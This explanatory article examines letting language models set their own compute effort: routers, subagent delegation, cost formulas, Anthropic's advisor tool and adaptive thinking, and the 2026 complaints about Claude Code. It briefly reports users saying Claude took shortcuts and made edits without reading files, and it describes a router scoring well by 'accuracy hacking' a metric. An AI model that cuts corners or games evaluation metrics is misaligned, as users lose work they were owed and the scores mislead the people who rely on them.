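# Letting AI models decide how much compute to spend on each task

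## What a user hands over when a model decides how hard to work

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can use very different amounts of computing on the same request. It can answer at once or first write out thousands of words of working, and it can do a job alone or start other model runs to share it. This computing takes time and money. Traditionally, a person fixes the amount in advance by picking a model and a setting, but users increasingly leave the choice to the model. Self-selection means the model decides how much compute a task gets, or which model handles it.

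Whether letting a model choose its own effort is a good idea depends on the alternative. The model should do better than a fixed setting, starting with low effort and raising it only after a failure, or choosing at random, which is harder to beat than it sounds.

### Tokens, reasoning and effort levels

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers charge by the token. Reasoning tokens are those a model generates while thinking, before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a request can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show these tokens to the developer but bills them as output.

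The charge for one request is small, but charges add up over many requests. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, lists a price of $10 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. At that price, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, or 20.5 cents if the model first produces 20,000 reasoning tokens. The user also waits longer, because a model produces its tokens one after another.

An effort level is a setting that controls how much work a model puts into a request. OpenAI's levels run from "none" through "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. Anthropic offers similar levels for Claude. OpenAI recommends low effort for work such as data analysis and drafting, and medium for coding agents. It recommends "xhigh" only when a developer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the extra cost and delay.

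Within any one of these levels, OpenAI's models still use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so a developer who sets "medium" leaves part of the decision to the model. The provider can also change how much thinking a level produces. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company lowered two of the thinking settings for its GPT-5.2 model on January 10, 2026, because users seemed to prefer faster responses, and lowered the "Extended" setting as well by mistake. Until it restored that setting on February 4, users who had chosen longer thinking got less of it than before.

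A hard cap is a limit on tokens or money that the software enforces whatever the model decides. OpenAI's cap counts both the reasoning and the visible answer. A response that reaches the cap ends, possibly before the first visible word, and the developer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI therefore suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. A cap limits spending but doesn't direct it to where it is useful.

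### Agents and subagents

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result, and chooses the next action. Each step can add new reasoning tokens, and the model also receives the record of earlier steps as input again. A model that answers a question may reason once, while an agent that repairs a program may reason a hundred times, so a few unneeded tokens at each step can add up to a large bill. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, is an agent that researches across a user's apps and files and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and websites.

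A lead model plans a job and hands parts of it to subagents, which are separate model runs that each do one part and report back. Each subagent has its own context, meaning the text it has in front of it while it works. Several subagents can run at once, so the job may finish sooner. Some can run on a cheaper model, and the lead model's own context stays free of detail. But the lead model has to write instructions for each subagent and read each report, and a subagent often has to reread material the lead model has already read, so a job can easily cost more even when it finishes sooner. In October 2026, OpenAI added parallel agents of this kind to GPT-6 Pro, its model for difficult tasks in ChatGPT.

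### Which decisions, and when

Someone who gives a job to such a system and adds no further instructions has handed over at least four decisions:

- whether to reason before answering or acting, and for how long
- which model does each subtask
- how many subagents to start
- when to stop

The decision about when to stop is the easiest of these to overlook. An agent that stops early leaves the job unfinished, and one that stops late spends money on polishing, or on a problem it was never going to solve. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has had a generally available "goal mode" since May 2026, in which the user defines an outcome and success criteria and Codex keeps working toward them. The agent mostly decides how much work to do to meet those criteria.

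It also matters when the model decides. A choice made up front rests only on the task description. During the attempt, the model has more evidence. For example, it has opened the files and may have found that the bug is not where the user thought it was. It can then reason for longer, start a helper or give up. After the attempt there is a result, and sometimes a test that the result passes or fails. The evidence improves as the job goes on, but more money has already been spent. Choosing a model for a subtask usually happens up front, while the length of reasoning is partly settled as the model writes.

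### Four alternatives to self-selection

The simplest alternative is a fixed setting, with one model and one effort level for everything. This makes costs fairly predictable, but it spends too much on easy tasks or too little on hard ones. A written rule can match spending to the task a little more closely. For example, a team might have a cheap model search the files and an expensive one design the database. Anyone can read and correct such a rule, but somebody has to choose the categories in advance, and a task's category is often a poor guide to its difficulty.

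Escalation after failure means starting with an attempt that uses little compute, then using more only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. This requires no forecast of how much compute the task needs, but it does require a way to check the result. A programmer with good automated tests has one, while a person who wants a persuasive letter does not.

The remaining alternative is a router, a separate component that picks a model for each request. The best-known example launched with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam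 Altman, the switching had broken for part of a day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Fortune (2025) noted that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and many critics blamed the router for the disappointment.

OpenAI then removed the router in stages. It ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the Free and Go plans in December 2025, made it an optional setting for paying users in March 2026, and retired it for the Plus and Pro plans on September 14, 2026, keeping only automatic switches made for safety. By the end of October ChatGPT had a slider for the amount of thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and automatic extra thinking remained as a setting in ChatGPT Business. The removal is weak evidence about how well the router chose. OpenAI's stated reason for removing it for free users was to "maximize choice", and a company can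 drop a feature that works because people dislike it.

Wang, White and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions and tasks, from coding and mathematics to office work. They compared each router with one that picks randomly between two models, the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash and the expensive Claude Opus 5 at high effort, with the odds set so that both routers cost the same on average. No commercial router beat the random one, and the worst fell 10.5 percentage points short. The routers' choices followed question difficulty weakly or not at all, and most routers sent nearly everything from one source, such as one set of mathematics problems, to the same model.

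Some of that shortfall arose because many of the routers chose among models that were not worth their price, rather than from poor judgement. Wang and colleagues also built a router that sends harder questions to the stronger model, but it did no better than random routing at the same cost. They suggest that routing between two well-chosen models can improve results only a little. However, they tested single questions, and routing may help more with an agent's job, which involves a long mixture of steps.

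GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store and build software, gives that mixture as the reason for its own project. GitLab's *Intelligent Model Selection* (2026) describes a task group that the company set up on August 31, 2026, with a target end date of October 9. GitLab's customers already choose a model for each AI feature, but that model then handles every request, even though a single job mixes steps such as reading a file with complex reasoning. The group planned to measure small and large models on representative tasks, and only then to route between them, with a switch to turn routing off quickly. To succeed, the project had to match the large model's quality and show a measured reduction in cost. The group listed a router in which a language model judges each task's difficulty only as a possible later addition, without committing to it. Measuring first seems right, because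 otherwise nobody could tell whether the routing was saving anything.

### The decision rule

All of these arrangements are attempts at the same calculation. Let V be the value of success in dollars, p(e) the probability of success at effort level e, and c(e) the cost at that level, including the cost of waiting if waiting matters. The best choice is the level e that maximises

V·p(e) − c(e).

With two levels, high effort is worth using when V × (p(high) − p(low)) is greater than c(high) − c(low). The benefit depends on how much the extra effort improves the odds of success, not on difficulty itself, and on a hopeless task extra effort improves them very little. Wang and colleagues found that sending the stronger model the questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending it the hardest fifth, where both models often failed. A model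 that works harder whenever a task looks hard will therefore waste some of its effort.

Many routers use a version of the same rule, predicted accuracy minus weighted cost, which is the formula above divided by V. Wang and colleagues object that a router can score well under this rule by saving the strong model for questions with short answers, where it is cheap to use. They call this "accuracy hacking". In their data, giving the strong model the fifth of questions with the shortest answers came within 1.6 points of giving it the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. The objection is strong when every success counts the same, as on a benchmark. A user who cares more about a long, hard question can give it a larger V, but someone then has to tell the model that the question matters more.

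The idea of treating computation as an action, with benefits and drawbacks to weigh, is much older than language models. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald described it in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* as rational metareasoning, which means reasoning sensibly about how much to reason. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a student summary (Liu, 1999), says further computation is not worthwhile when the expected gain doesn't justify the time it takes, or when it cannot make a difference.

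The 1989 paper *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* defined an "expected value of computation" and used it to control how much effort a program puts into a problem or subproblem before it acts or moves on to another. A lead model today is in a similar position. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) pointed out that whatever a system spends on deciding how to think is no longer available for the task. For example, a model might use 2,000 tokens to decide whether a task deserves 3,000.

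### What good judgement is worth: 100 tasks

Suppose a user has 100 tasks, 70 easy and 30 hard. The model solves 95% of the easy tasks at either low or high effort. It solves 20% of the hard tasks at low effort and 70% at high effort. Each run costs $0.30 at low effort and $1.30 at high effort.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 72.5 | $30 |
| Always high | 87.5 | $130 |
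| Perfect sorting (hard tasks high, easy tasks low) | 87.5 | $60 |
| Random sorting (any 30 tasks high) | 77 | $60 |

Random sorting spends as much as perfect sorting, but on average 21 of its 30 expensive runs go to easy tasks, where they change nothing. Perfect sorting therefore solves 10.5 more tasks, and that difference is the value of good judgement here. Comparing perfect sorting with "always low" would overstate that value, because spending the same money at random would gain 4.5 of the 15 extra tasks on average.

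The best choice of effort also depends on how much success is worth. On a hard task, high effort costs an extra dollar and raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, so it is worthwhile once success is worth more than $2. On an easy task, it is never worthwhile. A user who cannot tell the two apart gets an average gain of 15 percentage points for that dollar, and should choose high effort for every task if success is worth more than about $6.67, and low effort otherwise. Compared with the better of these two fixed settings, perfect sorting gains at most $70 over the hundred tasks, or 70 cents a task, however valuable the tasks are. The cost of any tokens the model uses for sorting reduces that gain.

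Even perfect sorting does worse than an oracle, an imaginary chooser that knows every outcome and cost in advance. If high effort solves every task that low effort solves, and repeating a run changes nothing, an oracle would skip the 12.5 tasks that fail at both levels, use high effort only for the 15 that need it, and solve the same 87.5 tasks for $41.25. No real chooser can do this, but it gives an upper bound on how well any chooser could do.

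Under the same assumption, escalation after failure does very well. The model tries everything at low effort for $30, and a check finds 27.5 failures. Running those again at high effort costs another $35.75. The user gets 87.5 solved tasks for $65.75, only $5.75 more than with perfect sorting, and nobody has to predict which tasks need high effort. This assumes that the check is free and never wrong, and that failed attempts do no damage. When conditions are close to these, choosing the effort level up front can improve very little on escalation.

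## Letting the main model pick cheaper models for coding work

Programmers often run a coding agent on the best model they can get, even though much of the work, such as renaming a function or updating a test, hardly seems to need it. The user could let the lead model choose cheaper models and pass that work to them. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, set this up with one sentence on July 3, 2026.

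Willison was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku cost progressively less. Prices were about to go up, and another developer, Jesse Vincent, had suggested saving Fable tokens by telling Fable to use other models for smaller tasks and to decide which ones. Willison told Claude Code to "use your judgement to decide an appropriate lower power model" for all coding tasks and to run that model in a subagent.

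Claude saved this in a memory file, which Claude Code stores with a project so that later sessions can follow it. Below Willison's sentence, Claude added a reason (writing code rarely needs the top model) and a procedure. When a task is mainly writing or editing code, Fable starts a subagent with self-contained instructions. It uses Sonnet for substantial work and Haiku for trivial or mechanical edits, and it reviews the result before committing it to the project. Fable handles design, auditing and other work that depends heavily on judgement itself.

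Willison asked for judgement, and on the first day Claude replaced most of it with a written rule. Fable still has to decide whether each task is substantial, trivial or too delicate to hand over, but it no longer weighs each one from scratch. Willison had also already made part of the decision by asking for a lower-power model every time.

Willison reported the same day that it seemed to be working well, that he was getting a lot done and that his Fable allowance was shrinking more slowly. This is one user's impression, without a comparison, and the allowance was almost bound to last longer once other models were writing the code. Willison didn't say whether that code needed more fixing, and nobody knows whether a fixed rule that Sonnet writes all the code would have worked just as well.

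### Why the Claude Code team prefers judgement to rules

Willison got the broader idea of trusting the model from a public conversation he had hosted two days earlier with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team. For example, they thought it better to let Fable judge when a test is worth writing than to tell it to run tests only for larger features.

The transcript, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), includes their reasons. Wu argued that the model always receives a rule, even if the rule is right only 90% of the time. For example, the team used to tell Claude to verify every user interface change, which is wasteful when someone only wants a few words replaced. Restricting the rule to "larger" changes leaves it unclear what counts as large. Shihipar worried more that a standing prohibition can contradict what the user later asks for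 and confuse the model.

The team acted on this view by removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports no measurable loss on the team's coding evaluations from the change. For example, the team replaced an instruction to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. Older models still get the long prompt because their comments were often wrong without such rules.

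This is decent evidence that the newest models can do without most of those rules, but little evidence that they choose resources well. A model can use the surrounding code to decide how many comments to write, but to decide whether Haiku can handle a task, it must predict how another model will perform. Anthropic also reported no costs, and a model could pass every coding evaluation while costing twice as much as necessary. OpenAI did report costs for a similar change, in advice that Willison quotes alongside the transcript. Leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its coding-agent runs and cut costs by 33–67%. But those gains came from removing repetition and clutter, and they don't show whether the model allocates work well.

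Willison asked whether Fable and Opus give Haiku more detailed instructions because it has less judgement. Wu said the team had no hard data. Shihipar added that a larger model sometimes needs fewer tokens than a smaller one on a hard problem, so using a model with a lower price per token doesn't always cost less.

The best evidence that rules about effort can waste money comes from a customer-support benchmark. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic added one outdated instruction or setting at a time to a clean prompt. "Verify twice" made Opus 5 look up orders twice on every refund, and "be maximally thorough" led to dozens of unneeded searches. When Claude Code audited the prompts and removed such material, Opus 5.5's costs fell by about 9% and its accuracy rose by around two percentage points. However, the faults were planted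 deliberately, and some of the accuracy gain came from fixing a setting that had made the system reject requests. The test supports deleting bad rules about effort, but it doesn't show that the model's own judgement is better than good rules.

### Settings that users keep for themselves

Four days after Willison's post, Anthropic published contrary advice on effort. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) recommends using the default effort level for most tasks and treating any change as a general preference rather than a task-by-task decision. Effort in Claude Code affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks, and how far it goes before returning to the user. Like OpenAI's models, Claude already varies the amount of work it does within a level, so a user who adjusts the level for every task partly duplicates what the model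 does.

Hallie does suggest changing settings after a failure, but the user has to diagnose what went wrong. If Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, the user should raise the effort. If Claude had everything it needed, clearly tried and was still wrong, the user should pick a larger model. Hallie also recommends a smaller model for stretches of routine work, such as edits the user can describe precisely, so the advice on choosing a model is fairly close to that in Claude's memory file.

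Frequent switching also adds costs. Providers store the text a model has already processed in a prompt cache, which makes it cheaper to reuse at the next step. Martin explains that each cache belongs to one model, so a subagent on a different model can't use the lead model's cache. With most Claude models, changing the effort level mid-conversation also invalidates the cache, though Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are exceptions.

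In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a Codex user complains that temporary subagents inherit the lead model's high reasoning setting, so even looking something up in the documentation can use much more of the shared allowance than expected. The user asks for a model and an effort level for each subagent, a ceiling that none can exceed, and a record of what each one used. Someone replied that the lead model should make these choices automatically and adjust them as the work goes on, but that experts should still be able to set them by hand. The two proposals fit together, because the usage records are needed to tell whether the automatic choices are any good.

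A user with test cases can also have the model search for a good fixed setting. Martin reports that Claude Code tried several configurations on a customer-support task, starting with Opus 4.8 at high effort and ending with Sonnet 5 at low effort. Accuracy dropped to 88.9% on Sonnet's first attempt. Claude then read the failures and added rules to the prompt, which raised accuracy on those tickets to 98.9%. On 14 tickets not used in the search, the final setup scored 90.5%, compared with 78.6% for the original, at about a fifth of the cost, though 14 tickets is a very small test. The cheaper model needed the extra rules, which makes it harder to drop the rules and delegate to cheaper models at the same time.

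### When delegating saves money

Let B be what the lead model spends on the brief, its instructions to the worker. Let W be the cost of the worker's run, and R the cost of the lead model's review. Suppose the worker fails with probability q, and the lead model then does the task itself at the direct cost D. Delegation saves money when

B + W + R + q·D < D.

All of these are costs for a whole task. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) recommends measuring cost per task because a model with a higher price per token can be cheaper if it finishes in fewer turns. Lecture slides from UT Austin also include the cost of human review and rework, and divide the total by the number of results that pass the quality check.

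Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5, and $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5. Storing new text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price. Rereading cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens on both Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, and $0.10 on Haiku 4.5. Moving from Fable to Sonnet therefore cuts the price of new input and output by three quarters, but the price per token of rereading cached text stays the same.

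Suppose Fable's conversation already holds 100,000 tokens, and the user asks for a large new feature. Building it directly takes Fable 40 steps, 80,000 tokens of new input and 30,000 tokens of output. The new input costs $0.80, the output $1.20 and the rereading $1.12, for a total of $3.12.

If Fable delegates the feature to Sonnet, it writes a 1,000-token brief. Sonnet is less efficient and takes 50 steps, with 120,000 tokens of new input and 40,000 of output. However, it has less to reread at each step because it starts with an almost empty context. Fable then takes three steps to review the work, reading 15,000 tokens and writing 3,000.

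Now suppose the user wants one label changed in a file that Fable has already read. Fable can do this in two steps, with 1,000 tokens of new input and 500 of output. If Fable delegates the change to Haiku instead, Fable has to write a 400-token brief, and Haiku has to read about 20,000 tokens of standing instructions and files before changing anything. Fable then takes one more step to check the result.

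| | New feature, to Sonnet 5.5 | Small edit, to Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief (B) | $0.06 | $0.04 |
| Worker's run (W) | $1.30 | $0.04 |
| Review (R) | $0.34 | $0.03 |
| Total before failures | $1.70 | $0.11 |
| Fable does it directly (D) | $3.12 | $0.07 |

Delegating the feature saves money as long as Sonnet fails less than about 46% of the time. At a failure rate of 15%, the expected cost is $2.17, a saving of 30%. Delegating the small edit loses money even if Haiku never fails. Even a free model would save little, because the brief and the review together cost about as much as the edit. Claude's memory file assigns this kind of task to the cheapest model, but it would be cheaper for Fable to make such edits itself or to delegate twenty at once.

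Martin warns that the lead model's cache can expire while it waits for a subagent, and this could also erase the saving on the feature. If Sonnet takes more than five minutes, Fable has to store its 100,000 tokens again for $1.00 instead of rereading them for 2 cents. At a 15% failure rate, the expected cost then rises to $3.15, slightly more than doing the work directly. A one-hour cache avoids this, but writing to it costs twice the input price.

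A subscriber like Willison may be limited by the Fable allowance rather than by money. If using Fable draws down the allowance in proportion to list prices, delegating the feature cuts Fable use by 72% at that same failure rate (with the cache intact), but cuts the total cost by only 30%. So Willison's impression could be accurate even if the saving in computing was much smaller.

### Delegent: what happened in a measured comparison

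In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) tested delegation with proper baselines. They modified Claude Code so that an expensive lead model does the main work and every subagent runs on a small model that users can host on their own hardware. Their main lead model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol at high effort. The small model was either Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation graphics card, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. The lead model decides what to delegate and whether to rely on the subagents' reports, but it doesn't choose which model they run on, because the software sends all their calls to the small one.

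Gu and Lin also gave the lead model little freedom in dividing the work. They told it that subagents cost far less and that it rereads the whole conversation at every step, so the cheapest plan is the one in which it takes the fewest steps itself. They told it to delegate investigating the code and running tests, but to make the code changes itself. The subagents' reports had to stay under 150 words, and the lead model was supposed to check any fact that a fix depended on.

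This is nearly the reverse of the arrangement in Willison's memory file, where the cheap models write the code and the expensive one checks it. Gu and Lin also cite a study by Samway and colleagues (2026), who found that cheap models were worth using as planners in teams of coding agents, but not as implementers. Sonnet is far stronger than a model that runs on a laptop, so this doesn't show that Willison's division of work fails. But it suggests that writing the code may be the wrong part to delegate to a cheaper model.

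The baseline used the same software, with GPT-6.1-Sol as both the lead model and its subagents. On 50 long programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, the lead model solved 29 with or without Qwen as its helper, but using Qwen cut its cost per task from $2.11 to $0.70, or $0.81 if a provider were paid to run Qwen. On 50 shorter tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both setups solved 46, and the cost including Qwen fell from $0.24 to $0.14. When the lead model delegated searching, it answered 663 of 694 questions correctly, the same number as without Qwen, and its own cost fell by 59%.

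The small models could not have done this on their own. On 30 of the DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved five and MiniCPM solved none. But delegation increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38, and the shorter tasks took about twice as long.

Savings grew with the length of the task, as the break-even calculation suggests. On coding tasks where GPT-6.1-Sol alone made fewer than 25 calls, delegation typically cut the cost to about 60% of that of working alone, but on 11% of these tasks it cost more. On tasks of more than 200 calls, delegation cut the cost to about a quarter and never cost more. The lead model could have saved a little extra by working alone on the short tasks where delegation cost more, but it evidently didn't identify them.

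To find out what produced the savings, Gu and Lin ran the DeepSWE tasks with and without their instruction, and with different models as subagents. The costs below are for GPT-6.1-Sol, relative to the first row.

| Subagents | Instruction | Solved, of 50 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 28 | 55% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | No | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
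| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Yes | 30 | 34% |

Gu and Lin credit roughly three fifths of the saving with Qwen to the instruction and two fifths to the small model, but that split depends on the order of the steps. Adding the instruction first saves 40 points, and switching to Qwen then saves 27 more. In the reverse order, the switch saves 45 points and the instruction saves 22. The instruction's share is therefore between a third and three fifths.

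Part of that share is unrelated to choosing models well. The instruction also tells the lead model not to keep a task list, and GPT-6.1-Sol had been making 23 calls per task to maintain one and message its subagents. It stopped making nearly all of these calls and cut its test runs from about eight per task to one or two.

The rows without the instruction come closest to showing how much of the saving comes from the lead model's own judgement. With Claude Code's defaults, GPT-6.1-Sol started subagents on 98% of tasks. Replacing those subagents with Qwen nearly halved the cost and led to one fewer task being solved, which could easily be chance. Replacing them with the weaker MiniCPM led to seven fewer, and adding the instruction made up that loss. The lead model's unguided choices were therefore good enough when the helper was fairly capable, but probably not when it was weak.

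But Gu and Lin didn't compare these choices with random delegation or with a fixed script that always sends investigation and testing to the small model. Their results show that a lead model can follow a good division of labour and save a lot of money, but not that it would have come up with that division itself.

Lead models also respond differently to the same instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts, and it used its helpers mainly to learn about the code before its first edit. Its briefs were about 130 words long, compared with 45 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Its cost fell only to 69%. It solved an average of 38 tasks with the small models and 34 alone, although Gu and Lin don't claim that delegation improves performance. The same instruction may not produce the same saving with another lead model.

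### Letting the cheap model ask for help

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) introduced a tool for the reverse arrangement, in which a cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, does the whole task and consults Opus when it meets a decision it can't reasonably solve. Opus reads the conversation so far and returns a plan or a correction, or tells the cheaper model to stop. Because Opus does none of the task itself and its advice is typically only 400–700 tokens, most of the output is billed at the cheaper model's price. The developer can cap the number of consultations, but the cheaper model decides when to consult Opus within that limit.

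Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming tasks, and cost 11.9% less per task. The comparison is a little unfair because Sonnet used adaptive thinking when it worked alone but no thinking when it had the advisor, which may explain some of the saving. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an advisor, with thinking off in both cases. With the advisor, it still scored 29% lower than Sonnet but cost 85% less per task.

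These figures show that advice from a stronger model helps, but not whether the cheaper model asks for it at the right moments. Anthropic's developer guide, *Advisor tool*, has some of the most direct evidence on this, because it compares the models' own timing with fixed rules. When the cheaper model decides for itself when to ask, it tends to ask too rarely on coding tasks. Anthropic tried a prompt that requires a consultation before the first change to any file, however small, which the prompt describes as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". This raised Haiku's pass rate on an internal coding benchmark by roughly 7.5 percentage points over the default guidance.

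The same prompt lowered Haiku's score by about four points on a web-research benchmark, where it had done better when left to ask for advice sparingly. A gentler reminder, which the software sends early in a task if the model has not yet asked for advice, raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by roughly seven points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly hurt Opus. When a model would normally have waited until at least its seventh turn to ask, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of three to four points, perhaps because the model asked before it had learned enough about the problem.

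Anthropic tested a similar rule about consulting before any change on Opus working with an advisor of its own. The rule raised pass rates by 7 to 10 points on tasks where Opus had been asking too little, but it led Opus to ask needlessly on others, and the net effect on a mixed set of tasks was roughly zero. Anthropic recommends against using the rule by default. This fits the Claude Code team's view that stronger models need fewer rules, but it is less encouraging for the advisor arrangement, which relies on the weaker model to decide when to ask for help.

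## Claude's adaptive thinking and the Claude Code complaints of 2026

With the advisor tool, a model decides a few times per task whether to ask for help. In the mode Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, Claude makes decisions far more often, choosing at every request whether to reason before it answers or acts, and for how long. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become careless. The head of Claude Code found signs that adaptive thinking was partly responsible, but Anthropic's official explanation didn't mention it.

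### How Claude decides whether to think

Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* explains that Claude judges how complex each request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. Claude may answer a simple factual question straight away but reason at length about a difficult bug. An agent makes many requests, each a single call to the model, while it works on one instruction, and Claude can also reason between actions, for example after it reads a file. Most of the reasoning typically comes in the first request after the user writes a message. Later requests that only process the result of an action can skip reasoning, and the amount per request tends to fall as a conversation gets longer.

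The effort level is the main control over these decisions.

| Effort level | How Claude thinks |
|---|---|
| Low | As little as possible, and not at all on simple tasks |
| Medium | Moderately, and sometimes not at all on simple queries |
| High | On most requests that benefit from it, and deeply on complex tasks |
| Xhigh | More readily and more deeply than at high |
| Max | Most readily and most deeply, with no constraint on length |

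As Hallie explained, the effort level also changes more than Claude's thinking. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, it affects every token Claude produces, so at lower effort Claude also takes fewer actions and writes shorter instructions for them. Comparing two effort levels therefore doesn't isolate the value of reasoning.

The same level can also mean different things on different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test them again. Most models default to high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium, so a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level drops from high to medium.

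The prompt's wording can also affect whether Claude thinks before answering. A developer can tell Claude in the system prompt to respond directly when in doubt, or add a sentence to a single message. "Please think hard before responding" makes thinking more likely on that turn, and "Answer directly without deliberating" makes it less likely. Anthropic recommends setting the effort level first, because the effect of such sentences can depend on their exact wording. They also don't work on some newer models. In Anthropic's tests, asking Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

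### Fixed budgets, token caps and the cache

Before adaptive thinking, developers set a thinking budget, a target for the number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens and suggests starting at 16,000 or more for complex tasks. Claude may stop well before the target. The main difference is that Claude thinks on every request with a fixed budget, but can skip reasoning entirely with adaptive thinking.

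Only older models still accept a fixed budget. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as offering no adaptive thinking. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 accept either mode, although Anthropic now advises against using the fixed budget with them. The preview version of Mythos, a larger model, also accepts either mode. Opus 4.7 and the models that followed it reject a fixed budget. On Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, developers also can't turn thinking off.

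Users of current Claude models therefore can't run the most direct test of adaptive thinking, which would give the same model the same tasks with a fixed budget. Without that test, they can't directly verify the claim in AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, part of the cloud service's documentation for Claude, that the adaptive mode "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget.

An effort level is soft guidance that changes how Claude behaves but doesn't guarantee any number of tokens. The max_tokens setting is a hard cap. Like OpenAI's cap, it covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, but it applies to only one request. An agent that makes 40 requests with a cap of 16,000 tokens each can still produce 640,000 tokens, which would cost $25.60 on Fable 5.2. A cap low enough to control the bill for the whole job would probably cut off some of the hardest requests before they finish.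 When responses hit the cap, Anthropic advises raising it if the request needed the reasoning and lowering the effort level if Claude was overthinking.

Changing the effort level partway through a conversation can prevent the prompt cache from reusing stored text. The cache can reuse text only if the new request starts with the same text, and Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt, so a prompt with a new level no longer matches what was stored. The guide demonstrates this on Opus 5.5 with the opening of a novel. The first request stored 3,546 tokens, and the second read them from the cache. The third request switched from medium to low effort and had to store all 3,546 again.

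In a 100,000-token conversation on Fable 5.2, switching to lower effort would have to save about 24,500 output tokens to cover the cost of caching the conversation again. Several newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, let the developer avoid this by attaching the new level to a late message, which leaves the earlier text unchanged. A sentence asking for more or less thinking also preserves the cache if it goes into the newest message. Adaptive thinking avoids the problem because the amount of reasoning varies while the setting stays the same, which gives it an advantage over adjusting the level by hand at every step.

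### How the dispute began

Adaptive thinking became the default in Claude Code on February 9, 2026, with Opus 4.6. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that it "tends to work better than fixed thinking budgets across the board", but gave no figures.

The default effort level was high at first, but some users found that Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium and announced the change in a dialog box inside Claude Code. Around the same time, Claude Code stopped showing Claude's reasoning. Cherny said hiding the reasoning affected only the display.

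Complaints spread over the following weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that many developers found Claude worse at following instructions, more likely to take shortcuts and more error-prone on complex work. Many of them suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the lower default but denied that a shortage or the needs of Mythos had influenced it.

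The most detailed complaint came in early April from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). She filed an issue, a public problem report, on Claude Code's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The issue contained a log analysis that the programmer Ben Vanik had Claude write. The analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. They contain 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file.

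### What Vanik's logs show

| | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
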